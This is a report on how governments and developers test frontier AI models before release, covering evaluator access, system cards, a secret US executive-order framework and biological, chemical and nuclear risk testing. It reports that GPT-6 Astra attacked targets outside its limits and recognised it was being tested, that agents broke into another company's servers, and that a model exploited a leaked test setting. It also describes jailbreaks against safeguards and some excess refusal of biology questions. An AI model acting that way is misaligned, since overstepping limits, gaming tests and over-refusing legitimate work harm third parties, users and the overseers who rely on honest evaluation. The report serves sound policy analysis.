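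Testers can give developers feedback much faster than they publish results. According to BrainAI Pro, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and built an attack that got past its protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. Somebody then has to check that the fixes work.

After an issue emerged with GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external testing showed the final configuration blocking every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. UK AISI could not properly verify that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The article concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is slightly too strong, since OpenAI had test results, but nobody in government had confirmed them. If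 a developer changes its safeguards in the last days before a launch, the testers' report may accurately describe a version that will not be released.

UK AISI has also published findings across many models at once. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is its first public analysis of trends in the evaluations it has run since November 2023.

### Testing after release

In their 2024 report on Claude, the institutes planned more extensive tests after release. They expected firmer conclusions from longer evaluations with more resources that monitored the model under realistic conditions. Testing after release also means that the checkpoint no longer changes during the tests, although the developer can still update the safeguards.

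CAISI's work on Claude Fable 5 is a recent example. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and trained a new classifier, a filter that detects and blocks dangerous requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

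Testing both sets of safeguards was sensible because it could show whether the new filter made a difference. This report's only source for CAISI's conclusions is Anthropic, the company whose product was being tested. Anthropic's post doesn't describe CAISI's methods, how long the tests took or how often the attacks succeeded. It says the new filter stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but doesn't attribute that figure to CAISI.

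### What system cards disclose

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card or model card, a document describing the model and the tests that informed its release. The public often learns from these cards that a government took part in the testing. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* named both institutes as testers of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, along with METR, an independent evaluation group.

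OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes UK AISI's tests of the model's behaviour. In simulated cyber exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the limits it had been given, but UK AISI found no case of it sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. The findings are detailed and some are unflattering, but the card omits how long UK AISI had for testing and which checkpoint it used. It gives both for Apollo Research, a private evaluator. The table lists these tests alongside the others described above. It also includes SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

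| Model and date | Tester | Length of access | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | CAISI and UK AISI | "Limited period" | Pre-release version |
| o1, December 2024 | CAISI and UK AISI | "Limited period" | Early version without full safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | CAISI | Not stated | Original and revised safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI, on behaviour | Not stated | Not stated |
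| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days | Near-final version |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | Pre-release versions, with and without safeguards |

These details help readers decide how much weight to give the results, as Apollo's entry shows. For two of its three days, Apollo had fast access to a checkpoint whose written reasoning it could read. It found that Astra often recognised that it was being tested. Given that and the short time available, Apollo believed that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Readers can't weigh UK AISI's results in the same way because they don't know the test conditions, although UK AISI is candid about other limitations, such as its use of simulations.

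Google has disclosed less. *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, covers the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025. Google did not answer when Fortune magazine asked directly whether UK AISI had taken part in testing. The model card, published a week later, did not mention outside testing. Google then updated it to refer to unnamed "third party external testers". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* commits it to involving outside parties only "where required or appropriate".

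The same complaint came up with Gemini 3, for which Google published a separate safety document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that Google had still not named its external testers, so readers could not tell whether a government institute was among them. He suggested that named testers could confirm the basic facts on the day of release and say whether they had any urgent concern, even if their full reports took longer. All of these documents predate Google DeepMind's May 2026 agreement with CAISI, and the company's practice may have changed since.

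## What does the June 2026 executive order add, and why is its framework secret?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The order gave the government a second way to examine models before their release. CAISI's agreements continue, but the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are mainly responsible for the new work. The order is public, but the White House has refused to release the framework that sets out how developers take part.

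### What the order sets up

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) takes up three pages in the Federal Register. Its third section concerns new AI models and gave the agencies 60 days to do two things.

The order required agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. The agencies also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order gives no other definition of that term. People who haven't seen the threshold can therefore only guess which models qualify.

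The director of the NSA makes the determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The wording is slightly ambiguous, because "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* takes it to mean that the director makes the final decision on each model. This is the more natural reading, since somebody has to apply the threshold once it exists. The order lists the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among the people to consult on designing the process, but not on the determination. It never mentions CAISI.

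The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who will also get early access. These partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before criminals have an equally capable one. Elsewhere, the order says rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities might need covered models for defence.

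The order's window of up to 30 days ends when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although news reports often describe it as the 30 days before release. The public would presumably get the model after those partners. The order doesn't say how long the partners' access lasts before public release, so a model could reach the public well over 30 days after the government first saw it. The order also sets no minimum for the government's access, so a developer could offer two days. A full 30 days would be much longer than the three days that Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra.

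### Cyber abilities only

The order contains no equivalent process for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It creates no benchmark or threshold for them and assigns no official to decide whether a model has become dangerous in one of these fields. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but was mediocre at breaking into computers, would not be a covered frontier model.

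Government testers might still ask a covered model about biology while they have access to it. The order doesn't forbid this, but access is subject to "use" requirements, whose details belong in the unpublished framework. The three agencies in charge also have little reason to try, since their expertise is in computer security and finance. In practice, government CBRN testing before release still depends on CAISI's agreements and the Department of Energy's weapons experts.

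| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | National security in general; CAISI's mandate names cyber, biological and chemical risks | Cyber |
| Models | Those the developer agrees to share | Those above a classified threshold |
| Government lead | CAISI | NSA, Treasury, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Length of early access | Not published | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
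| Detailed terms | Not published | Withheld |

The spring's events readily explain the focus on hacking. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, and there was no comparable public shock in biology. But if the government believes it needs a formal threshold for one dangerous ability, it is hard to see why it should not also have one for a model's ability to help make a biological weapon. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House's fact sheet on the order, gives no reason for the difference.

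### The clause against licensing

The last provision in the order's section on new models bars reading that section to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The fact sheet repeats this limit and contrasts it with what it calls the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach".

Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement unless a new or existing law authorized it, and the order cites no particular statute. On this view, the president never had the power that the clause gives up.

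The clause also covers only its own section, and the government has other powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of them to impose the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the framework, the suspension also covered Claude Mythos 5 and took effect within 90 minutes, and nobody had used that power before to control access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Before then, only "trusted partners" chosen by government agencies had regained access to Mythos 5. The order uses the same phrase.

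The complaint comes from a party to a lawsuit, and some of its claims are made only "on information and belief", including that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit who could use its newest models. Still, a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary framework that summer would have known what had happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. That goes beyond the text of the order, which lets a company refuse early access, but it may well describe how the choice felt to developers.

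Developers cannot refuse the label because, as Breaking Defense (2026) notes, they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments. The agency can buy access to a released model like any other customer, or download it if its weights are open. It then shares its assessment with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its own model did. The White House's fact sheet describes a benchmark against which industry "may assess" its own models, but the order doesn't promise companies that opportunity.

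If a developer refuses early access, the government would not have the model during the period the framework exists to provide. The Congressional Research Service warns of such gaps if major developers decline to take part. It adds that the criteria might be too narrow, or the review too short, to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in one place would attract spies and thieves.

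### CAISI's reports stop

CAISI's position had been weakening since the spring. Collin Burns was removed as director in April. In May, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and described a White House fight over who would review the most powerful models and how much of that work the public would see. One practical reason for the pause may have been that publishing cyber scores while the NSA was designing a classified test might reveal roughly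 where the secret threshold was. That would not explain holding back results on biology or safeguards.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June to object (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported a role for the NSA and acknowledged the risk that adversaries will steal American technology, but he asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed to CAISI's two reports on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, from September 2025 and May 2026. In his view, such reports help American researchers and warn businesses away from insecure Chinese products.

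In July, CAISI published assessments of Chinese models, so the halt was incomplete, temporary, or limited to some kinds of report. Treating American and Chinese models differently would make some sense. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model without signing a confidentiality agreement, and an unflattering report harms a foreign competitor. A report on an unreleased American model might expose a company's secrets or embarrass a firm that had volunteered for testing. If officials did draw that line, though, the public would learn less about the American models that most Americans use than about foreign ones.

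The centre published assessments in July but had stopped again by November. PBS News reported that month that the White House had asked for informal reports. Such an arrangement would make it easier to discourage publication without leaving a written instruction, though the request isn't evidence that anyone altered a finding.

### A framework for invited companies

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe its contents or name the companies that had seen it. Observers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies only the benchmarking process. According to Axios, the official responded that the government would not "broadcast" a document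 to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

The next day, White House staff took invited companies, including Nvidia, through the text. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details of the final version before that meeting, and that the framework was expected to mirror reviews already under way. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources familiar with the discussions who said the White House planned to share the details only with participating companies and not publish the framework. The order doesn't require publication.

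Because the framework is secret, it is unclear whether it applies to open-weight models. The order makes no exception for them, and Axios' sources said open-source models came up at the meeting. But Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes the framework as a way to review models whose code is not public. If that is right, a developer could avoid the framework by publishing the model for anyone to download, even though such a release is the hardest kind to reverse.

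Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters especially to Britain. In October, the administration dropped its request to keep unreleased models from UK AISI, but whether the framework itself contains a restriction is unknown. Axios could not establish in August whether any foreign government might qualify as a trusted partner.

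### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act lets anyone request federal records, which the government may withhold only under specific exemptions. The group also asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the administration launched in July to coordinate work on finding and fixing software flaws. After the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days, Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

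In its complaint, Protect Democracy requests the framework's text, the terms for taking part, the names of the participants and the criteria for granting access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It argues that the request is urgent because the information becomes outdated. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so before an ordinary lawsuit ends, several might go through a review that outsiders can't examine.

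By 9 September, a coalition from the left and the right had also called for the framework to be published, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News covered it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The government then released 132 pages of records, sooner than many people expected, but heavy redactions covered most of the important material. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

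On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before. The fullest account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the official letter and an index of 30 records, 60 pages in all. They fall into three groups:

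| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal deliberation or privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation or privilege |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, confidential business information |

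In the index, the government revealed, perhaps unintentionally, that the messages name partners cleared for early access to a covered model and that the first dates from five weeks before the agencies finished the framework. So the government was apparently already choosing who could use such models, which fits the complaint's account of how Mythos 5 returned to service. According to the letter, the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This suggests, but does not prove, that being a customer of a leading AI company is an important route to early access.

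The only record the government identified as dealing with legal authority is the draft order, dated nine days before Trump signed the final version. A purely voluntary programme may not need much legal authority, since the government is free to ask companies for help. It would need more if officials were deciding which models companies could release, as Protect Democracy alleges.

The refusal is also hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The national security exemption protects only properly classified information, and the government claims in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the document later, or some passages may have been classified all along. If only some passages were classified, the government would usually black those out and release the rest,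 but it says it cannot reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed, so as of 6 November they remained the government's claims.

### The argument over secrecy

There are good reasons to keep parts of the system secret. If the benchmark's tasks became public, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer measure how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. A company that knew the threshold could also aim to score just below it. Criminals could use published results to choose the best model for the attack they were planning, and a rival state would learn how far ahead American models were. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to find out which organisations held a powerful model that the public could not yet use.

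Developers may share more if they trust the government to keep the information confidential. A company that shows officials an unfinished model also reveals its plans, and it will hesitate if the results could appear in a public report before it has fixed the problems. Confidentiality also predates this administration. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing either, though CAISI did publish reports under them.

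Critics object that because the process is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is too high, whether the tasks resemble real attacks, or whether officials treated two similar models alike. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the criteria, the trusted partners and the reasoning behind each outcome are all hidden. Protect Democracy particularly fears favouritism, and notes that secrecy prevents Congress from overseeing the terms and courts from reviewing the government's actions. In its complaint, it also contrasts the government with OpenAI, which published a 37-page report about six weeks after its AI agents broke into another company's servers in July. Independent evaluators published their own analysis the same day. They have no way to know whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure.

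Secrecy also affects companies unequally. A large company that attended the August meeting can plan a release around the framework, while a small one has to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. According to Stan, open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Critics quoted by Nolan warn that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. The official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That may reduce the unfairness, but it doesn't help companies that haven't been invited or haven't been founded yet.

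The arguments for secrecy are strongest for the test tasks and the threshold, neither of which Protect Democracy has requested. They are reasonable for the partners' names, at least while a model remains unreleased. They are much weaker for the framework, if it is the procedure the order describes for requesting a review, sharing a model and protecting it from leaks. The government could publish that procedure without revealing the test tasks. Knowing, for example, that a developer must submit a form, or that officials must delete their copy of a model after 30 days, would not help anyone carry out an attack.

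Test results are a harder case, because detailed results can guide an attacker. But CAISI and UK AISI found a workable compromise in 2024, when they published their cyber scores and described their methods but withheld UK AISI's biology findings. The NSA could take the same approach under the new order. After each model's release, it could publish the number of models it has assessed and designated, and perhaps a general account of its methods. Attackers would learn little from that, and Congress would at least know how often the government was using its new power.

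## How are biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological risks tested?

Testers measure abilities that a weapon-maker would need and that researchers can examine safely, such as working out why an experiment failed, because they cannot build a weapon to see whether a model helps. The published tests range from written exams, which are quick and cheap, to long sessions with specialists, which are closer to how an attacker would use a model.

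Almost all the public evidence concerns biology, and most of it comes from developers and their contractors. UK AISI withheld its biology findings from both 2024 reports, and CAISI had stopped publishing by November 2026. But companies and governments share some suppliers. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited tests by SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit where they work. They add that SecureBio also has a biology research contract with CAISI. The company results therefore probably give a fair idea of the kinds of test governments use, but not of how any model performed in government tests.

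### Question sets marked against experts

The best-known question set is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. PhD-level virologists wrote the questions and reviewed each other's. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. A random guess has about a one in 15 chance of being right on a question with four statements, and about one in 1,000 with ten.

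This strict marking helps explain why even experts do badly. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52% and beat every expert who had taken the test. OpenAI reports 56% for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both released in September.

Each developer chooses the level of expert performance its model has to match. Anthropic considers a VCT score notable if it reaches the experts' average, while OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of experts. Leading models now score so far above both thresholds that the choice hardly matters for VCT, but it matters more for OpenAI's other question sets. Two of these test whether a model can find the fault in a laboratory procedure, and another covers tacit knowledge, which people learn through lab work and seldom write down.

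| OpenAI's question sets | Questions | Expert baseline | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Faults in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Faults in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra scored below the experts on published procedures but above them on unpublished ones, mainly because the experts did much better on the published procedures. OpenAI tested 19 scientists on one set and 12 on the other, so each baseline depends on a small number of people. The 80% baseline for tacit knowledge is the score OpenAI got by taking the experts' most common answer to each question, and a group's consensus usually scores higher than its typical member.

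SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of the score. This works well when a model refuses very few questions, but if it refuses many, the remaining ones may be unusually easy or hard. Claude Opus 4, for example, outscored GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test about especially dangerous human pathogens, but it refused more than 90% of the questions, so the comparison means very little.

Question sets are also becoming less useful for telling the leading models apart. GPT-5.5 outscored essentially all the experts on four SecureBio sets. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that newer model set records on three of the four, and Astra then scored slightly below it on two of them. When Anthropic updated its VCT software, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four sets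 in the table because models may have reached the highest scores those sets can usefully measure.

In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well below experts on most of CAISI's biology tests. A year later, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models were up to 90% better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. A low score on a question set is still good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a high score is much harder to interpret because knowing why an experiment failed is only part of being able to carry it out.

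### Long answers marked by specialists

A multiple-choice test can't measure whether a model gives useful advice in its own words, so some testers ask for long answers and have specialists mark them. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind with 1,010 prompts about bacterial threats. The researchers aimed to include only prompts that people could not answer with ordinary search tools, so they made the comparison with the internet when choosing the prompts. The model they tested, which they did not name, was freely downloadable and refused only about 8% of the prompts.

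Fifteen specialists marked 942 answers. Each rated between 200 and 400, an average of roughly three to six ratings per answer. Some had PhD-level training in microbiology, while others knew about biodefence or how terrorists and states run covert operations. This mix makes sense because an attack also involves planning, buying things and avoiding the police.

The specialists judged how accurate, complete and novel each answer was, and how dangerous it would be if made public. They also estimated how likely an ordinary user was to accept it instead of looking elsewhere. This last rating matters because a correct answer only helps an attacker who believes it, and believing a confident wrong answer could set an attacker back by months.

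The method is also more secure, because the prompts come without reference answers and a leak would reveal less than the leak of a test with its answers. But it is labour-intensive, and a developer that releases a model every few weeks would struggle to repeat the exercise each time. All three specialists who tried a prototype marking tool ran into technical faults and switched to a simpler one.

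SecureBio's World Class Bio test has 96 questions about knowledge that only a few leading experts have. The model writes its own answers, and a marking guide lists what each answer must and must not contain. GPT-5.5 scored 53%, and Astra scored 62%.

### Agent tasks in software

Testers can also give a model tools and a biological task to complete on a computer. SecureBio has a set of three such tasks, which combine biology with programming. GPT-5.5 beat the median human expert on them but set no records. Reviewers found its biological reasoning strong, though it sometimes made simple mistakes, such as submitting a program with faulty indentation.

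In a second set of nine tasks, the model uses specialised biological AI tools to redesign proteins. GPT-5.5 refused so many of these tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. In some runs it announced a refusal but then did part or all of the work, so counting refusals would understate how much help it gave.

Anthropic has a better human comparison for a task from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. In this task, Mythos 5.1 studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts how others will perform, and designs new ones. Dyno had given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, who had two to three hours to complete it. The model had two hours. It beat at least 75% of them at design and 90% at prediction, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human score for prediction. Dyno has never published the data, so the model is very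 unlikely to have memorised the answers.

Without a human baseline, the developer has to choose a pass mark, and two developers can choose very differently. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Dyno data to test predictions about a harmless virus that carries gene therapies. Anthropic considers a score notable if the model's own reasoning beats a basic use of ESM-2, a free AI model trained on proteins. Mythos 5.1 met that standard. OpenAI measures how well the model ranks the variants, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Astra scored 0.53 and failed, because OpenAI had set the pass mark at 0.60. It would have passed under a rule like Anthropic's, since ESM-2 scored 0.29. The companies gave their models different data and scored them differently, so these results don't show which model is better.

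Astra also failed OpenAI's three other new tests of biological design and prediction. OpenAI set the pass marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting them was difficult.

A score can also reflect a fault in the test. In an older OpenAI test, the model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target and was not told how many were correct. The name of a setting in the test software revealed that there was only one, and some versions of the model detected this. OpenAI has retired that test. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether a model can produce designs that get past the checks DNA suppliers make on orders. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten targets, but Anthropic no longer considers the scores a meaningful guide to whether the designs would work, because the automatic marking can pass useless designs and fail sound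 ones.

### Structured probing by experts

In the most realistic of these tests, specialists question a model freely and follow up on its answers. SecureBio had three PhD scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spend about 22 hours with GPT-5.5. In one exercise, they gave it a set of samples and a research aim, and the experiments it proposed largely matched a study that had been completed but not yet published. On risky subjects, the model tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical detail. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much the model could help a novice, but that it might still help an experienced scientist, who needs general direction more than detailed instructions.

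Anthropic's experts try to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model and then rate the results on fixed scales. They score uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 means the model added nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time, and 4 means it offered rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. They also score whether the plan would work, from 0 to 3. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2, and those who had tested Mythos 5 thought the new model was no better. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4 for uplift.

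The same experts judged the scenarios largely feasible, but they had guided the model and could correct its mistakes. Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a new or enhanced agent with the model, and reviewers rated those plans only marginally feasible. Across the exercises, the model gave figures that turned out to be guesses and made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more. Experts who challenged it usually caught these errors, while less knowledgeable users carried them forward.

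Anthropic also tested the model on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to produce a plan. Two were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but independent graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With only five teams, this is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but it suggests that a model can close much of the gap between a trained biologist and a specialist. Whether a model can bring a novice up to a biologist's level is a separate question, which trials comparing people working with and without a model address directly.

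### How developers decide on safeguards

Developers have usually added safeguards because they could not rule out a danger, without having shown that it existed. An early example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections, because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous uplift (*System card*, 2025). In August 2025, OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology and chemistry, meaning able to give a novice meaningful help with a known severe threat, although it had no "definitive evidence" of this.

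Developers apply the same reasoning to current models. Astra beat the expert baseline on three of the four question sets, so OpenAI treats it as High but acknowledges that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. Anthropic assumes that Mythos 5.1 has crossed the lower of the company's two chemical and biological thresholds. It therefore screens conversations in real time, limits who can get exemptions, pays outsiders to report weaknesses and protects the model from theft. Anthropic considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but "not negligible".

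This caution is reasonable because a missing filter could contribute to an epidemic, while an unnecessary one annoys biologists and their students. But unnecessary filtering does inconvenience people who have no interest in weapons. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced a change that cut by about 85% the number of biology questions the system diverted to a weaker model. The questions that had triggered the filter included requests to explain symptoms and laboratory results.

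For the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, Anthropic looks for weaknesses that would stop the model from replacing a scarce specialist. It found that Mythos 5.1 had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, occasionally misreported the findings of scientific papers, and made plans that ignored practical limits. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion for similar reasons. In both cases, the company still added restrictions on advanced biology rather than rely entirely on that judgment.

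The evidence for these weaknesses comes mainly from a few experts, because Anthropic considers its automated tests insufficient on their own. The experts used a version without safeguards, and Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence because it suspects that version showed the weaknesses more strongly than the finished model does. OpenAI relies more on scores at its own upper level, "Critical", and kept Astra below that level because the model failed all four new design and prediction tests.

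Neither approach gives outsiders an easy way to predict when a company will decide that a model has crossed a risk threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for the November model. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders thought the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the higher threshold but asked what score would have changed the decision. That question is harder to answer because Anthropic also updated the threshold that year, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

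### Chemical weapons

There is much less public evidence on chemical risks than on biological ones, although companies and CAISI's mandate list the two together. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because the possible harm is greater, and uses the results as indicators for both fields. The two abilities may not always rise together, so the tests could miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology, since none of the four question sets behind the High rating is about chemical weapons.

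Anthropic had only three chemists rate Mythos 5.1. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and equal to Mythos 5. The third gave it 0, the score for a model no better than a textbook. With ratings that far apart, the average would be almost meaningless, and the obvious remedy would be to ask more chemists. The automated weapons tests in the system card that reports these ratings all concern biology.

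Chemical risks can be tested with sets of chemistry questions, as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. But the two joint government reports from 2024 contain no chemical weapons results, so outsiders have little to compare with the detailed virology results.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear risks are the hardest of the four for a company to test, because many of the correct answers are restricted data. The US government has long interpreted the Atomic Energy Act to mean that information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone at a private company who has never seen a classified document. A company that hired physicists to write an accurate guide for grading a model's answers might therefore create material it had no right to keep.

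Having a government scientist mark the answers can still reveal sensitive information. If the scientist tells the company that a particular answer is correct, this confirms what was only a guess. Even a total score could be sensitive, since a hostile state could infer from a high score that the model was worth querying.

In the published work between Anthropic and the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, testing for nuclear and radiological risks stays inside the government. An earlier Anthropic system card had a separate section on these risks. According to the company's 2025 cards, it ran no such tests itself. The NNSA had been testing Claude models since 2024 and gave Anthropic only high-level measurements and guidance, which Anthropic did not publish.

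The most concrete public result is a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, which Anthropic announced in August 2025 and developed with the NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that Anthropic's technical staff could work with, and Anthropic used it to generate artificial conversations. In preliminary tests, the classifier sorted 96% of conversations correctly. When Anthropic ran it on real conversations, it also flagged some that only discussed news from the Middle East.

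The 96% figure describes the filter, not what Claude knows about weapons. It may also be a poor guide to how the filter performs in daily use, where almost everyone who asks about nuclear technology is harmless. If one in 1,000 of these conversations were dangerous, a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about ten false alarms for every dangerous conversation.

The tests are not published, so readers have to trust that the NNSA asked good questions and that Anthropic acted on the guidance. That is uncomfortable, but publishing the tests would be worse. The weapons-related tests in Anthropic's September 2026 card are all chemical or biological, so the card doesn't show whether the NNSA examined that model.

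### Radiological weapons

There is less public evidence about testing for radiological risks than for the other three. The 2025 arrangement between Anthropic and the NNSA covered both radiological and nuclear weapons, but the classifier's published result concerns nuclear conversations.

Secrecy is a weaker reason for saying little about radiological testing, because a dirty bomb does not depend on a secret weapon design, and universities and hospitals openly teach people to handle radioactive material. A company could probably write a set of radiological questions and compare a model's answers with those of health physicists, who specialize in radiation protection, much as SecureBio did with virologists. But if an attacker's main problem is getting the material, testers would learn little about the danger from a high score.

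### The STREAM standard

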